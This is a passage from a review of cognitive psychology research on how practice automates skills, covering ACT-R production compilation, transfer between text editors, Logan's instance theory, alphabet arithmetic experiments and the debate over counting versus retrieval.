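These numbers are limited evidence for the model, because a model can be too slow throughout and still have a high r², and almost any model that improves quickly and then levels off will correlate well with ten points from a learning curve. The keystrokes are a better test, and the model's slowest steps were also the students' slowest. The model also changed its strategy without being instructed to. At first it brought in one plane, landed it and fetched another. As it got faster, planes arrived more quickly than the runways could take them, so it began to keep Hold Level 1 stocked while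 giving priority to landings. Other researchers had observed both strategies in people.

Some of the mismatches arose because the model always checked whether it could land a plane before doing anything else, so it never moved several planes in a row, as a person might. The model also started with an efficient strategy and knew where everything was on the screen. The students had to learn both, and when Lee and Anderson studied people learning the game, they attributed most of the early speed-up to this learning. Much of the students' early gain may therefore have come from learning facts about the screen, whereas the model's came from compiling instructions.

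A later model separated the two kinds of learning. Anderson and colleagues had 16 people identify aircraft on a simulated naval radar screen over two days. Participants identified an average of 12.1 of the 32 possible aircraft in the first six-minute scenario and 30.4 in the last. The model had to learn the positions of the menu items as well as compile its instructions. When the researchers disabled either kind of learning in the model, much of the improvement disappeared.

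They also traced what happened between the last two keystrokes of an identification. Early on, the model tried to retrieve the position of "Save" from memory, failed, searched the menu, read the label and pressed the key 1.738 seconds after the previous one. By the end, the interval was 0.300 seconds, the time a finger needs to return, start moving and strike. Compilation removed the intermediate steps, but only after the model had found "Save" often enough to retrieve its position from memory. Memory for particular items therefore accounted for a good part of the speed-up, even in a model of learned procedures.

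### Text editors and shared rules

If a skill consists of rules, practicing one task should help with another to the extent that the two share rules. Kevin Singley and Anderson proposed this in the 1980s and tested it with text editors. *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills* (Taatgen, 2013) describes the experiment and reanalyzes its results.

Students at a secretarial school corrected marked-up pages for three hours a day over six days. Some used Emacs, which displays a page of text with a cursor. Others began with ED or EDT, older editors that show one line at a time and require typed commands, and switched to another editor after two or four days. On their first day, students using ED needed 115 seconds per correction. Students who switched to ED after two days of EDT needed 46 seconds, and those who had used ED all along needed 44 by then. Practice with EDT therefore saved 69 seconds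 per correction, compared with 71 for practice with ED itself, a transfer of 97%.

To predict these figures, Singley and Anderson wrote out the production rules for each editor and calculated what proportion two editors shared, counting frequently used rules more heavily. They tested the predictions on planning time, which leaves out the typing itself:

| Part of the correction | Switch | Observed transfer | Predicted from shared rules |
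|---|---|---|---|
| Getting to the line | ED to EDT | 87% | 68% |
| | EDT to ED | 91% | 75% |
| | ED or EDT to Emacs | 61% | 39% |
| Changing the line | ED to EDT | 105% | 90% |
| | EDT to ED | 99% | 85% |
| | ED or EDT to Emacs | 62% | 27% |

Shared rules correctly predict that practice on one line editor helps more with the other line editor than with Emacs. Stored responses to particular corrections would explain little of this, since the editors used different commands for the same correction. But the predictions are too low in every row, and the one for changing a line in Emacs is less than half of what the students achieved.

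Taatgen thinks the rules are too large a unit. To delete a line, a person types a period and "d" in ED, "d" in EDT and control-K in Emacs, so the complete rules differ. But all three rules check that the instruction is to delete a line, send a command to the fingers and move on to the next stage. Taatgen split the rules into small elements that each compare or copy one piece of information, and let practice combine these into larger units that several tasks can use. His model predicted 66% and 57% transfer to Emacs, much closer to the observed 61% and 62%. To make these predictions, the model rearranges the elements of each new task to overlap as much as possible with what it has already learned. People may do something similar, but this is an assumption, and it raises the predicted transfer.

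The model also predicts that transfer shrinks as practice continues, because rules that suit only one task replace combinations that suit many. Some experiments with arithmetic and analogies are consistent with this prediction. A researcher who tests transfer only after very long practice could therefore mistake a compiled procedure for a set of memorized answers.

More evidence that people learn rule by rule comes from a computer tutor for the programming language LISP. Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, reports that the tutor matched each step of a student's work to a production rule and recorded how performance on that rule changed. Improvement followed an orderly curve when Anderson grouped the steps by rule, but not when he grouped them by surface features such as writing a variable. Errors and response times fell sharply between the first and second use of a rule, then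 slowly. Anderson suggested that compilation might explain the sharp drop, but warned that the drop depended on how he had averaged the data. The drop also fits poorly with the later version of ACT-R, in which a new rule needs dozens of repetitions before it can compete. Students may instead have remembered how they solved the earlier problem.

### When the fact is a past answer

In the Hold Level 1 example, the fact built into the rule came from the instructions. It can also come from the learner's own experience. In Taatgen's shorter article, a player has successfully landed a DC-10 on a wet runway. When a similar decision comes up, one general rule starts a memory search for a past success, and another repeats what worked. Compilation merges these two rules and the remembered landing into a rule to land DC-10s on wet runways.

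This rule is about as specific as one of Logan's instances, and it began as one. The player stored a single encounter along with the response, then retrieved it to answer a new problem. Compilation removed only the retrieval step. The example is an illustration of what the mechanism can do, since Taatgen and Lee left experience-based rules out of their 2003 model. An earlier model by Taatgen did include some, which it used to avoid combinations of plane, weather and runway that had turned out to be illegal.

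Anderson had already used rules this narrow in 1982 to explain letter search. If A, J and N are always targets, a general rule for comparing letters with a remembered list compiles into separate rules, such as IF the letter is A, THEN say "yes". A person no longer has to keep the list in mind, so its length stops mattering. Anderson added that the old rules continue to operate alongside the new ones, and that whichever finishes first determines the response. This race is very close to Logan's race between an algorithm and memory. Evidence of a race, or of learning tied to particular items, therefore cannot decide between the two accounts.

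An ACT-R model can also answer without a compiled rule. ACT-R stores every completed goal as a fact, so a model can answer directly from past cases, and some ACT-R models rely on this. Evidence that people retrieve old answers in a task would therefore count against compilation as the explanation of that task, but not against ACT-R as a whole. An experiment could refute the theory only if the modeler states in advance which facts and general rules the learner starts with.

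The accounts still make different predictions about directional asymmetry and about how far the rule extends, which depends on what the learner did with the remembered case. Suppose a child wants the past tense of "walk", remembers "worked" and copies the pattern. In Taatgen's account, compilation turns this single example into a rule that adds "-ed" to any verb. The child should then quickly produce the past tense of a verb they have never heard inflected. In the simplest version of instance theory, a memory of "worked" doesn't help with any other verb.

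Compiled rules can also apply too broadly. In Taatgen and Lee's version of the DC-10 example, the plane has landed safely on the short runway, and the learner compiles a rule to land DC-10s there. The rule ignores the weather, even though the short runway is allowed only in some conditions. A player with this rule should quickly make a mistake when the weather no longer allows the short runway, whereas a player who stores each combination of plane and weather separately should slow down and work out the answer. The test is less decisive if players can also recall similar cases, because remembering a landing in good weather could then cause the same mistake.

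Addition allows a clearer comparison of the two accounts. Before ACT-R forms its final rule for 1 + 2 + 3, it forms an intermediate rule that replaces 1 + 2 with 3, whatever the third number is. Someone who has practiced only 1 + 2 + 3 should therefore solve 1 + 2 + 7 faster than before, because they need one retrieval instead of two, but should be no faster on 4 + 5 + 7. If practice had stored only the answer to the whole problem, they should be no faster on either new sum.

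## Alphabet arithmetic: is counting replaced or only made faster?

Adults have practiced addition for years, so it is too late to watch them stop counting. Logan therefore used alphabet arithmetic, which adults have to learn from the beginning. A person sees an equation such as C + 3 = F and decides whether it is true, that is, whether F is three letters after C. Hardly anyone knows the answer in advance, so people count "D, E, F" and compare the last letter with the one on the screen.

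The number in an equation such as C + 2 = E is the addend. The addend slope is the extra response time for each unit of the addend, which Logan put at 400 to 500 ms for beginners. They therefore take more than a second longer on C + 5 = H than on C + 2 = E. If they remembered the answers instead of counting, the size of the addend should make little difference, and the slope should be close to zero.

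### Twelve sessions of practice

In Logan's 1988 experiment, each person practiced with ten letters, either A to J or K to T, and the addends 2 to 5. Every problem had a true version and a false version whose answer was one letter off. People worked through 480 equations a session for 12 sessions. Logan counted the true and false versions separately, which gives 72 presentations of each equation. Later writers count them together and report 144 presentations of each problem for the same amount of practice.

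*Automatizing Alphabet Arithmetic* (Logan and Klapp, 1991) appears to describe the same experiment, with eight participants. *Transfer of training in alphabet arithmetic* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that the slope fell from 486 ms in the first session to 45 ms in the last. The same participants needed about 115 ms per letter to recite the alphabet. Logan and Klapp concluded that 45 ms was too fast for counting and that participants were now retrieving the answers.

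In a 13th session, the participants switched to the half of the alphabet they had not practiced. Their slope went back up to about 400 ms. Logan took this as evidence that they had learned particular answers rather than a better way of counting.

Logan and Klapp also showed that people can become automatic at this task without practicing the count. In one experiment, people learned six facts by rote and reached the same degree of automaticity in a single session. In another, people learned 6, 12 or 18 facts. As instance theory predicts, their progress depended on how often they saw each fact, not on how many facts there were. In a final experiment, there was no important difference between people who learned by checking equations and people who learned by memorizing them.

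These results show that people can answer quickly from memory alone. They are weaker evidence that people who practice counting end up relying on memory, because two groups can reach similar speeds in different ways.

### Counting by twos

Logan also argued that compilation does not fit this task. If practice merged neighboring steps, people should have started to count by twos, then by fours, and so on. Instead, he wrote, they went straight from counting by ones to remembering the answers.

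This is a good objection to Anderson's original composition mechanism, whose merged rules could still work for any letter. It has less force against production compilation, which could produce a rule that goes from C to D without searching memory, then one that goes from C to E, and eventually one that answers C + 3 directly. None of these rules would help a person count by twos from any other letter. Compilation would first make single steps faster and then end in something very like one of Logan's instances. It would also explain why the practice did so little for the other half of the alphabet. (Rabinowitz and Goldberg later tried to separate the two accounts by reversing the problems.)

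### The largest addend

One part of Logan's data did not fit his theory either. The learning curves for the addends 2, 3 and 4 were smooth, but the curve for 5 had a break after about 24 presentations, and people improved faster from then on. Several participants said they had deliberately memorized these problems because they were the hardest. Logan had done the same when he tried out the task, remembering G + 5 = L by his own name, Gordon Logan, and E + 5 = J by the psychologist E. J. Gibson. When he fitted separate curves before and after the break, the typical error of the fit for true equations fell from 206 to 90 ms.

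By the end of training, people were faster at adding 5 than at adding 4. A simple race between counting and memory can't produce this result if people remember all the problems equally well. Counting takes longer for 5, so memory would finish first more often, which could bring the times for 5 down toward the times for 4 but not below them. People must have remembered the problems with 5 better, or found some other way to handle them.

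In 2020, Thevenot, Dewi and colleagues showed in *Scrutinizing Patterns of Solution Times in Alphabet-arithmetic Tasks Favors Counting over Retrieval* that a straight line through the times for addends 2, 3, 4 and 5 is much flatter if the time for 5 dips. They estimated from Logan and Klapp's graph that the times for 2, 3 and 4 still rose by about 125 ms per letter after 12 sessions. That is close to the speed at which people recite the alphabet, so the main reason for ruling out counting no longer holds.

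Thevenot and colleagues tested whether the remaining slope would disappear with more practice. They had 19 students in Geneva practice the same problems at home for 25 sessions, seeing each problem 300 times. On true equations, the only ones they analyzed, the average response time fell from 3,246 to 1,547 ms. The slope fell from 472 ms in the first session to 163 ms in the twelfth and 108 ms in the last.

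From the sixth session on, the students were always faster at adding 5 than at adding 4, and by the last session the difference was 144 ms. Without the problems that added 5, the slope was 536 ms in the first session, 286 ms in the twelfth and 217 ms in the last. The change over the final 13 sessions was not statistically reliable.

Deliberate memorization could explain the dip, but probably not all of it. Logan and Klapp had found a similar dip when people memorized every problem by rote, so the largest addend seems to have some other advantage. Thevenot and colleagues suspected that problems at the edge of the set stand out. For someone practicing A to J, O is the right answer to only one problem, J + 5, and P is never the right answer, so they can reject P immediately. Leaving out J + 5 and its counterpart T + 5 reduced the final dip from 144 to 92 ms. Thevenot and colleagues attributed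 the remaining dip to deliberate memorization, as Logan and Klapp had.

They then ran a second experiment to see whether the dip would move. Twenty-one students practiced eight letters with the addends 2 to 6 for 12 sessions in the laboratory. The students ended up 112 ms faster at adding 6 than at adding 5, while adding 5 now took longer than adding 4. People therefore seem to pick out the largest addend in the set, rather than memorizing every problem that takes five or more steps.

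| Experiment | Slope in first session | Slope in last session | Last session without the largest addend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logan and Klapp, 12 sessions | 486 ms | 45 ms | About 125 ms |
| Thevenot and colleagues, 25 sessions | 472 ms | 108 ms | 217 ms |
| Thevenot and colleagues, addends up to 6, 12 sessions | 441 ms | 163 ms | 236 ms |

### Differences between people

These averages combine students who were doing different things. In the 25-session experiment, six of the 19 students became and stayed faster at adding 5 than at adding 4. Three of these six later became faster at adding 4 than at adding 3 as well, as if they were memorizing the problems from the hardest down. Another six never showed a dip, and after 25 sessions their times still rose by 265 ms per letter. The remaining seven showed a dip only in some sessions. In the second experiment, seven students developed a lasting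 dip, four never had one and ten were inconsistent.

The times of the students without a dip rose steadily with the number added, which supports Logan on one point. Someone counting by twos would need two moves to add either 3 or 4, so those problems should take about the same time.

It is less clear that they were counting faster. They may have been counting less often. Suppose that a person counts at the original speed on some trials and remembers the answer on the rest, and that remembering takes equally long for every addend. Then

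average slope = share of trials with counting × original slope

If people counted on only 40% of trials, a slope of 536 ms would fall to about 214 ms, almost exactly what Thevenot and colleagues found. In 1972, Groen and Parkman used the same reasoning to explain why adults' times for ordinary addition rise by only 20 ms per unit. Young children take about 400 ms per unit, so adults counting at that speed would need to count on only 5% of trials to produce the smaller slope.

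Thevenot and colleagues accept that even the students without a dip may have remembered a few answers. Average times can't show how many, though the spread of each student's times might. The experiments undermine Logan and Klapp's argument that counting must have stopped, but they don't establish how much of the improvement came from faster counting.

Many theories of arithmetic assume that people memorize small problems first, since they meet these more often and make fewer mistakes on them. Here all the problems appeared equally often, and people memorized the largest ones first. Thevenot and colleagues conclude that most retrieval theories need revision. Logan's theory fits this result better than most, because it treats counting and memory as racing to produce the answer, and memory should start winning soonest on the problems where counting is slowest.

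### False equations

In 1999, Jane Zbrodoff proposed another way to detect counting. Someone who checks A + 5 = E by counting can stop at E and answer "false", because they reach it after only four steps. To reject A + 5 = G, they have to count at least as far as F. On the first day of a 13-day experiment, people rejected answers that came too early in the alphabet 401 ms faster than answers that came too late. By the last day the difference had disappeared, and Zbrodoff concluded that people had switched from counting to retrieval.

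In *Automatization through Practice*, Dewi, Bagnoud and Thevenot (2021) looked for the same pattern in the data from the 25-session experiment. In the first session, the students took 3,304 ms to reject an answer one letter too early and 3,548 ms to reject one a letter too late, but only 3,246 ms to accept a true equation. If they had stopped counting when they reached an early answer, they should have been faster on those equations than on true ones, which need one more step.

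Dewi and colleagues concluded that people were not stopping early and suggested that Zbrodoff's participants had used shortcuts on some of the false equations. For example, anyone who knows that H comes right after G can immediately see that G + 3 = H is false.

The comparison with true equations is not decisive, however. People must count to the correct letter both to accept a true equation and to reject a late answer, yet rejecting the late answer took 302 ms longer. If answering "false" generally takes extra time, that delay could hide the time people save by stopping early.

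The last session provides better grounds for doubting Zbrodoff's conclusion. The average difference between early and late answers had again almost disappeared, but the students still rejected early answers about 160 ms faster than late ones when the addend was 2 or 3. For 4 and 5 they rejected early answers slightly more slowly, though not reliably so, and the differences largely canceled out. A reversal appeared among the students with a lasting dip, but not among those without one. The small average difference therefore doesn't show whether everyone had stopped counting.

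### Automated counting

Thevenot and her colleagues favor a third explanation of automaticity, automated counting. Unlike in retrieval or compilation, the person still goes through every step of the initial algorithm, but each step gets faster until the whole count takes a fraction of a second and goes unnoticed.

Automated counting is closer to Anderson's theory than to Logan's. ACT-R also allows steps to speed up without merging, because frequent use makes a fact such as "D comes after C" easier to retrieve. Unlike a theory of pure automated counting, however, ACT-R predicts that practice will eventually compile the steps as well.

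Chouteau, Mazens and colleagues (2021), in *A Computational Model of Counting along a Mental Line*, built a computer model of automated counting. The model has no way of retrieving a whole answer. It learns only to move from one letter to the next, and the time for each move depends on how often it has made that particular move before:

time for one step = 20 + 740 × e^(-n/72) milliseconds

Here n is the number of times the model has taken the step. A new step takes 760 ms. After 72 repetitions it takes 292 ms, after 144 it takes 120 ms, and after 288 it takes 34 ms. The floor of 20 ms comes from the slope for adults doing ordinary addition. Chouteau and colleagues chose the other two numbers in the formula to fit their own experiment.

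Adults already know the alphabet so well that the experiment used a new sequence of letters, beginning X G R Q D F, which 19 students memorized over a weekend. For the next three weeks, the students checked equations such as X + 3 = Q. Their slope fell from 760 ms in the first session to 82 ms in the fifteenth, but it remained statistically reliable.

The model reproduced the main pattern, with an average error of 274 ms. That is only 12% of the average response time, but by the last session the slope was 82 ms for each unit added, or 246 ms between adding 2 and adding 5. The error is therefore about as large as the effect that matters most at the end of training. A model that only counts also can't explain why, from the fifth session on, the students were no slower at adding 5 than at adding 4. That result suggests that some of them were remembering the answers.

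The model suggests a new interpretation of Logan's transfer test. If practice speeds up particular steps, such as the one from C to D, it should help little with a different part of the alphabet. People who practiced A to J never counted past O during practice, but 34 of the 40 new problems, which used K to T, required them to. Automated counting would therefore also predict a return to slow counting.

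A better test uses new problems that share steps with the old ones. Campbell and colleagues ran two such experiments with 48 people each. Participants might practice B + 5, which means counting C, D, E, F, G, and then solve B + 3, which needs only the first three of those letters. They practiced each problem only six times, so that most of them would still be counting. In both experiments, they were faster on problems like B + 3 than on problems from an unpracticed part of the alphabet. In the second, practice also helped when the starting letter was new but the answer was in a practiced sequence, such as D + 2 after practice on C + 3.

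Practice can therefore speed up counting itself, at least early on. Logan and Klapp had found no such benefit in one experiment, where people were about as slow on new problems with familiar letters as on problems with new letters. Their participants may have started remembering answers early and so had less practice at counting.

People's own reports are some evidence for retrieval. Compton and Logan's participants said they increasingly relied on memory during training, especially for the larger addends. Thevenot and colleagues reply that such reports are not always trustworthy. An automated count would also be too fast to notice, so people might mistake it for remembering. But Thevenot and colleagues don't think anyone's counting became automated in their own experiments. They put an automated step at about 45 ms, far below the slopes they measured, and think reaching this speed would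 take years. People who count at more than 200 ms per letter should still be able to notice that they are counting. The theory's strongest claim, that counting becomes unconscious, therefore depends on evidence from ordinary addition.

### Ordinary addition

Adults still take slightly longer to solve sums such as 3 + 2 when the numbers are larger. Chen and Campbell (2017), in *“Compacted” procedures for adults’ simple addition*, reviewed the case for explaining this by automated counting and rejected it. The evidence for counting included Fayol and Thevenot's finding that people added faster when they saw the plus sign 150 ms before the numbers, while seeing the multiplication sign early did not help them multiply. They proposed that the plus sign prepares a procedure, whereas people remember the answers to multiplication problems.

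Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet then tested 90 adults on all 81 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9. They focused on 51 who said they remembered nearly all the answers to small problems. When the two numbers were different and neither was above four, these people took 46 ms longer for each additional unit in the sum. There was no such increase when the sum was between 7 and 10 and one of the numbers was above four, excluding problems that added 1.

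To explain this, the researchers proposed that people adding 3 and 2 represent the 3 as three mental marks and match them one by one to the numbers 1, 2 and 3, then match two marks for the 2 to 4 and 5. Attention can hold only about four items, so the method would not work for larger numbers.

Chen and Campbell found several problems with this explanation. It implies that 4 + 1 and 3 + 2 should take equally long, because both require a count to five, but the 51 people were 48 ms faster at adding 1 and 4 than at adding 2 and 3. This is evidence against the proposed method but not against every kind of counting, because someone who starts from the larger number, as older children do, needs one step for 4 + 1 and two for 3 + 2.

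They also found no real boundary at four. With problems that add 1 excluded, the times rose in almost a straight line for sums from 5 to 8, including problems such as 2 + 6. The increase seemed to stop only because people were unusually quick when the answer was 9 or 10. Sums that make 10 are known to be easy to remember, which may also help with neighboring sums.

Another concern was that the 51 people had sometimes counted deliberately. The researchers asked how people had solved each problem only after those people had answered it six times. Someone who counted at first might have remembered the answer by then, and a few slow trials are enough to produce a small slope.

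Retrieval can also produce the slope without counting. In Campbell's 1995 model, similar problems compete when a person tries to remember an answer. Larger numbers seem more alike than small ones, as 7 and 8 seem closer than 1 and 2, so larger sums face more competition. When Chen and Campbell ran this model on the 12 small problems, its predictions correlated at 0.96 with the actual times, but it did not reproduce the extra speed of problems that add 1.

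Both explanations can therefore produce a shallow slope, which makes the slope a much less useful test. Chen and Campbell rely more on transfer. In several experiments, practice on problems such as 4 + 3 did not make people faster at related problems such as 3 + 2. Practice on some problems that add 0 did help with others, as expected if people solve them all by the same rule. Campbell and colleagues also reanalyzed earlier addition experiments, with 172 people in total, to look for the overlap effect they had found with letters. Solving one problem did not help with a later one that would need part of the same count.

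Supporters of automated counting have questioned whether transfer tests can detect every procedure, because practice on some problems that add 1 does not help with others, even though people may solve them all by the rule "say the next number". They could also argue that adults already count as fast as they can, so more practice makes no difference. But Chen and Campbell point out that people do get faster when they repeat the same problem, even one that adds 1. If counting can't get any faster, something specific to that problem must have improved, most likely memory.

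Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020) replied in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting* that Chen and Campbell had reached some of their conclusions by leaving out problems that a proper test of the theory must include. Baroody, in *A Commentary on Chen and Campbell (2017)*, also argued that their evidence for retrieval could be interpreted in other ways. Andras and Macizo (2026) still call the question "a heated debate" in *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children*. The lack of transfer is the strongest argument for retrieval, while the brain scans described earlier favor faster counting on the smallest sums.

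### Counting and retrieval together

The two processes can occur together. *A Computational Model of Basic Addition Solving* (2026) describes a model that learns to count faster and to remember answers at the same time. Practice speeds up each move from one letter to the next, as in the counting-only model, and solving a problem strengthens its link to the answer. For each problem, the model estimates how long counting and remembering would take and uses those estimates to choose between them, whereas Logan's race involves no such choice.

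In a simulation of three weeks of alphabet arithmetic, the model memorized the larger problems before the smaller ones, as people do. Counting five letters takes longer than counting two, so remembering the answer becomes worthwhile sooner with larger problems.

They also simulated an experiment in which some people practiced with neighboring starting letters (A, B, C) and others with every second letter (A, C, E). Problems with neighboring starting letters share more of their steps. For example, the step from E to F comes up in problems starting with A, B, C, D or E, but people who practice every second letter meet it only in those starting with A, C or E. The second group relied more on retrieval, and so did the model, because it had practiced each step less and counted more slowly.

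This result is difficult to explain by faster counting alone or by retrieval alone. In the simplest version of Logan's theory, counting never speeds up, so it should not matter whether the problems share steps. A model that includes only counting cannot account for a switch to retrieval. If both processes are included, the same person can finish training by counting for C + 2 and remembering the answer to C + 5.

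## Invented arithmetic: learning curves and the switch to memory

If people count on some trials and remember the answer on others, their average response time describes neither process. In *Bending the Power Law*, Rickard (1997) therefore repeatedly asked people how they had just solved a problem, then plotted a separate learning curve for each method.

The problems used an invented operation, pound arithmetic, so that no one would start with answers already in memory. To work out 4 # 17, a person subtracts the first number from the second to get 13, adds 1 to get 14, and adds that to the second number to get 31. Half of the problems left out the middle number, as in 4 # __ = 31, and took four steps. Eighteen students practiced 12 problems 90 times each over five sessions. After a third of the trials, they pressed a key to report whether they had used the steps, retrieved the answer from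 memory or done something else.

Almost everyone either calculated the answer or retrieved it from memory. By about the 60th exposure, people reported retrieval on nearly every trial. For 90 of the 216 problems (12 for each of 18 people), they reported calculation every time up to some point and retrieval every time afterward. For most of the others, they went back and forth only briefly. Rickard asked about each problem only once in three exposures, so he may have missed some switches back to calculation among the 90.

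### Two power curves and a bend

Under a power law with no floor, response time falls by the same factor whenever the amount of practice quadruples. Suppose that calculating takes 12,000 ms on the first trial, that retrieving would take 4,000 ms, and that both have an exponent of 0.5. Each time then halves with every quadrupling. Suppose also that each method's standard deviation is a fifth of its mean, and that the person moves from calculating to retrieving around the 16th trial:

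| Trial | Calculating | Retrieving | Share calculated | Average time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 ms | 4,000 ms | 100% | 12,000 ms | 2,400 ms |
| 4 | 6,000 ms | 2,000 ms | 100% | 6,000 ms | 1,200 ms |
| 16 | 3,000 ms | 1,000 ms | 50% | 2,000 ms | 1,095 ms |
| 64 | 1,500 ms | 500 ms | 0% | 500 ms | 100 ms |
| 256 | 750 ms | 250 ms | 0% | 250 ms | 50 ms |

Each method follows a power law exactly, but their average doesn't. The average first halves, then falls to a third of its previous value, then to a quarter of that, and then halves again. On a graph with logarithmic scales, where a power law is a straight line, the average bends downward during the switch.

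The spread behaves even more oddly. If p is the share of trials with calculation, C and R are the two mean times, and V is the variance (the square of the standard deviation), then

overall variance = p × V(calculating) + (1 - p) × V(retrieving) + p(1 - p)(C - R)²

The last term comes from the gap between the methods. At the 16th trial, it contributes 1,000,000 of the total variance of 1,200,000. The standard deviation therefore hardly falls between the 4th trial and the 16th, although each method has become half as variable. After that, it drops sharply. If the gap is large enough and people switch gradually, the standard deviation can rise for a while.

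Rickard's data showed this pattern. A single power curve fitted to all the trials overestimated the early times by a second or more and also overestimated the last ones. The standard deviations fit their curve even less well. Logan's alphabet arithmetic data had shown a milder form of the pattern, especially for the larger addends. When Rickard separated calculated from retrieved answers, the systematic errors in the fit disappeared.

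The evidence comes from the pattern of the errors, because the separate curves fit no better overall. Both descriptions accounted for 94% of the variation, and the separate curves needed nine adjustable numbers instead of five. In a second experiment, 21 students did alphabet arithmetic with addends of 3, 5 and 7. There the separate curves accounted for 97% of the variation with ten adjustable numbers, while the other description accounted for 95% with fifteen.

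A nineteenth student in the first experiment reported calculating almost every time. He was among the fastest at the start and the slowest by the end, and his curve had no bend. One person is weak evidence, but his curve shows practice without a switch to memory, which is the comparison relevant to the argument. In *The strategy specific nature of improvement*, Delaney, Reder and colleagues (1998) independently concluded from four mental arithmetic experiments that the power law applies to each strategy, not to the task as a whole.

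### A choice instead of a race

Rickard explained the two curves with the component power laws theory. It assumes that a person can complete only one retrieval from memory at a time. Each step of a calculation is a retrieval, such as 17 - 4 = 13, so the first step competes with direct retrieval of the final answer. Whichever wins suppresses the other, and the person continues with that method alone. Calculating strengthens both methods for that problem, whereas retrieving the answer directly strengthens only retrieval. Each problem has a single link to its answer, rather than the separate traces in Logan's theory.

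The theory also produces a power law within each method. After N trials, the strength of a link is

s = 1 - q^(N^c)

where q is slightly below 1. When someone sees the problem, the activation of the answer builds up over short cycles of processing and reaches roughly 1 - (1 - s)^i after i cycles. The person responds once it reaches a threshold, h. Solving for i gives

i = [log(1 - h) / log(q)] × N^(-c)

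The number of cycles, and so the response time, is a power function of practice. A calculation requires several such retrievals, and if their times share an exponent, the total time is also a power function. This result depends heavily on the formula assumed at the start, as Logan's does on the Weibull distribution. Rickard suggested that the formula could arise from many small connections that each strengthen exponentially at different rates.

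The race and choice accounts make different predictions about the transition from calculation to memory. If the two processes race, the faster one determines the response, so no response can take longer than memory alone would have taken on that trial. The mean and standard deviation of response times should still fall together. If people choose between the processes, they can spend three seconds calculating an answer they could have remembered in one, which produces the bend and the extra spread.

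Late in the transition, Rickard's students still took about 3,600 ms when they calculated, while retrieval took about 1,200 ms by the end of practice. If calculation and memory had been racing, dozens of traces must have failed to produce an answer within 3,600 ms. That seems unlikely, although the problems students were still calculating may have been the ones they remembered worst. In a race, the mean and standard deviation must also have the same exponent, but the mean's exponent was larger for 16 of the 18 students.

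If the algorithm races against memory, a slower algorithm should also lose after less practice. *A comparison of process and memory-based theories of automaticity* (Strayer, 1989) simulated such a race in a memory search task and found that slowing the algorithm made performance depend more on memory. In Rickard's theory, only the algorithm's first step competes with retrieval, so the number of later steps should make no difference. In the second experiment, students reported retrieval on 79.4% of trials for an addend of 3, 79.1% for 5 and 79.9% for 7. The addend also didn't affect their speed when they retrieved the answer.

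These figures are hard to reconcile with Thevenot and colleagues' later finding that people memorize the problems with the largest addend first. The results may differ because the students had only 24 equations to learn, few enough to memorize all of them at about the same rate. The conflict is also more about what guides people's choice of strategy than about whether they choose. In Patrick Lemaire and Robert Siegler's theory of children's arithmetic, for example, children choose one strategy at a time, but they base the choice on how fast and accurate each strategy has been overall.

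The best direct evidence for a race comes from people's own reports. When Brian Compton and Logan let people report that they had counted and remembered at the same time, people did so on 24% of alphabet problems. In a follow-up with eight more detailed options, such reports fell to 9%, and about half of the participants never made one. Rickard suspected that people were unsure what they had done. This is plausible, but his own experiments relied on similar reports and did not list "both" as an answer.

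Rickard also pointed to experiments by Carrier and Pashler, in which people could not retrieve a learned response while they were deciding whether a tone was high or low. But people had practiced those responses only a little, so the experiments don't show whether fully automatic retrieval could happen during another task.

### Individual curves

Rickard's separate curves were still averages over people and problems. In 2000, Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort refitted the 17 data sets one person at a time and attributed the power law to such averaging. Power-law and exponential curves differ greatly late in practice. With an exponent of 0.5, a power-law learner removes about 5% of the remaining room for improvement on the 10th trial but only 0.5% on the 100th, whereas an exponential learner removes the same percentage on every trial.

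This criticism weakens Rickard's claim that each method has its own power curve more than his claim that people switched methods. He averaged the logarithms of the times, which preserves a power law when each problem has one, but a power law in the average doesn't show that every problem follows one. A bend alone doesn't prove a switch, because an exponential also bends downward on logarithmic scales, so the argument for a switch needs the students' reports.

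Evans and colleagues found slow starts in most of these data sets, but this doesn't favor either a race or a choice, because theorists have used each to explain slow starts. Only two of the data sets favored a power curve over an exponential, and both came from mental arithmetic.

None of those data sets contained sharp transitions. Evans and colleagues found them in 71% of the individual series from another experiment, published by Rickard in 2004, that used hard alphabet problems such as F + 9 = O. In about half of all the series, people occasionally returned to their old, slow times after speeding up. A smooth curve cannot follow such reversals, and Evans and colleagues concluded that their formula was inadequate for those data.

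In *Modeling practice-related reaction time speedup using hierarchical Bayesian methods*, Lovelett, Vul and Rickard compared the two approaches for individual learners in several tasks. A model in which people switch to retrieval and then speed up along a power curve predicted unseen trials better than an exponential with a delay. In this model, calculation time stays constant until the switch. Logan made the same assumption, but Rickard made a different one in 1997, and a constant calculation time doesn't fit the student who kept calculating and still got faster.

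### Switches without self-reports

Tenison and Anderson (2017), in *The impact of practice frequency on learning and retention*, looked for switches in the response times. Thirty-five people practiced "pyramid" problems such as 8$4, which means adding four numbers, counting down from 8 (8 + 7 + 6 + 5 = 26). A statistical model sorted each person's times on each problem into phases, with a power curve within each phase and a jump between phases. Among versions with one to five phases, the three-phase version fitted best.

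Problems with more numbers to add took longer only in the first phase, which suggests that people had stopped adding by the second. Solution times at the start of the three phases were about 8, 3.3 and 1.6 seconds. Within a phase, the power curve's exponent was only about 0.1, so ten trials reduced the time by roughly a fifth, whereas each jump between phases at least halved it. Most of the improvement therefore came from the jumps. But all five versions used power curves within their phases, so the comparison didn't test whether a smooth exponential with a slow start would have done as well.

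Tenison and Anderson interpret the second phase as retrieval of a remembered answer. They suggest that in the third phase people no longer retrieve anything and the problem triggers the response directly, much as it would with a compiled rule. Response times can't establish this, because faster retrieval could produce the same times. Tenison and Anderson (2016), in *From computation to automization*, turned to brain recordings because processes that people carry out quickly are so hard to distinguish.

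The experiment also tested whether learning depends on the number of encounters. Some problems appeared once in each of ten blocks, and others appeared four times per block. The rarer problems reached the second phase after an average of about five encounters, and the frequent ones after about 14. Three days later, the phase a problem had reached predicted how fast people solved it, and practice frequency added nothing to the prediction. In the simplest version of instance theory, where every encounter leaves an equally useful trace, 40 encounters should have given a clear advantage over ten. However, repetitions of the frequent problems were also closer together, and closely spaced repetitions are known to produce weaker long-term memories.

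### What people switched to

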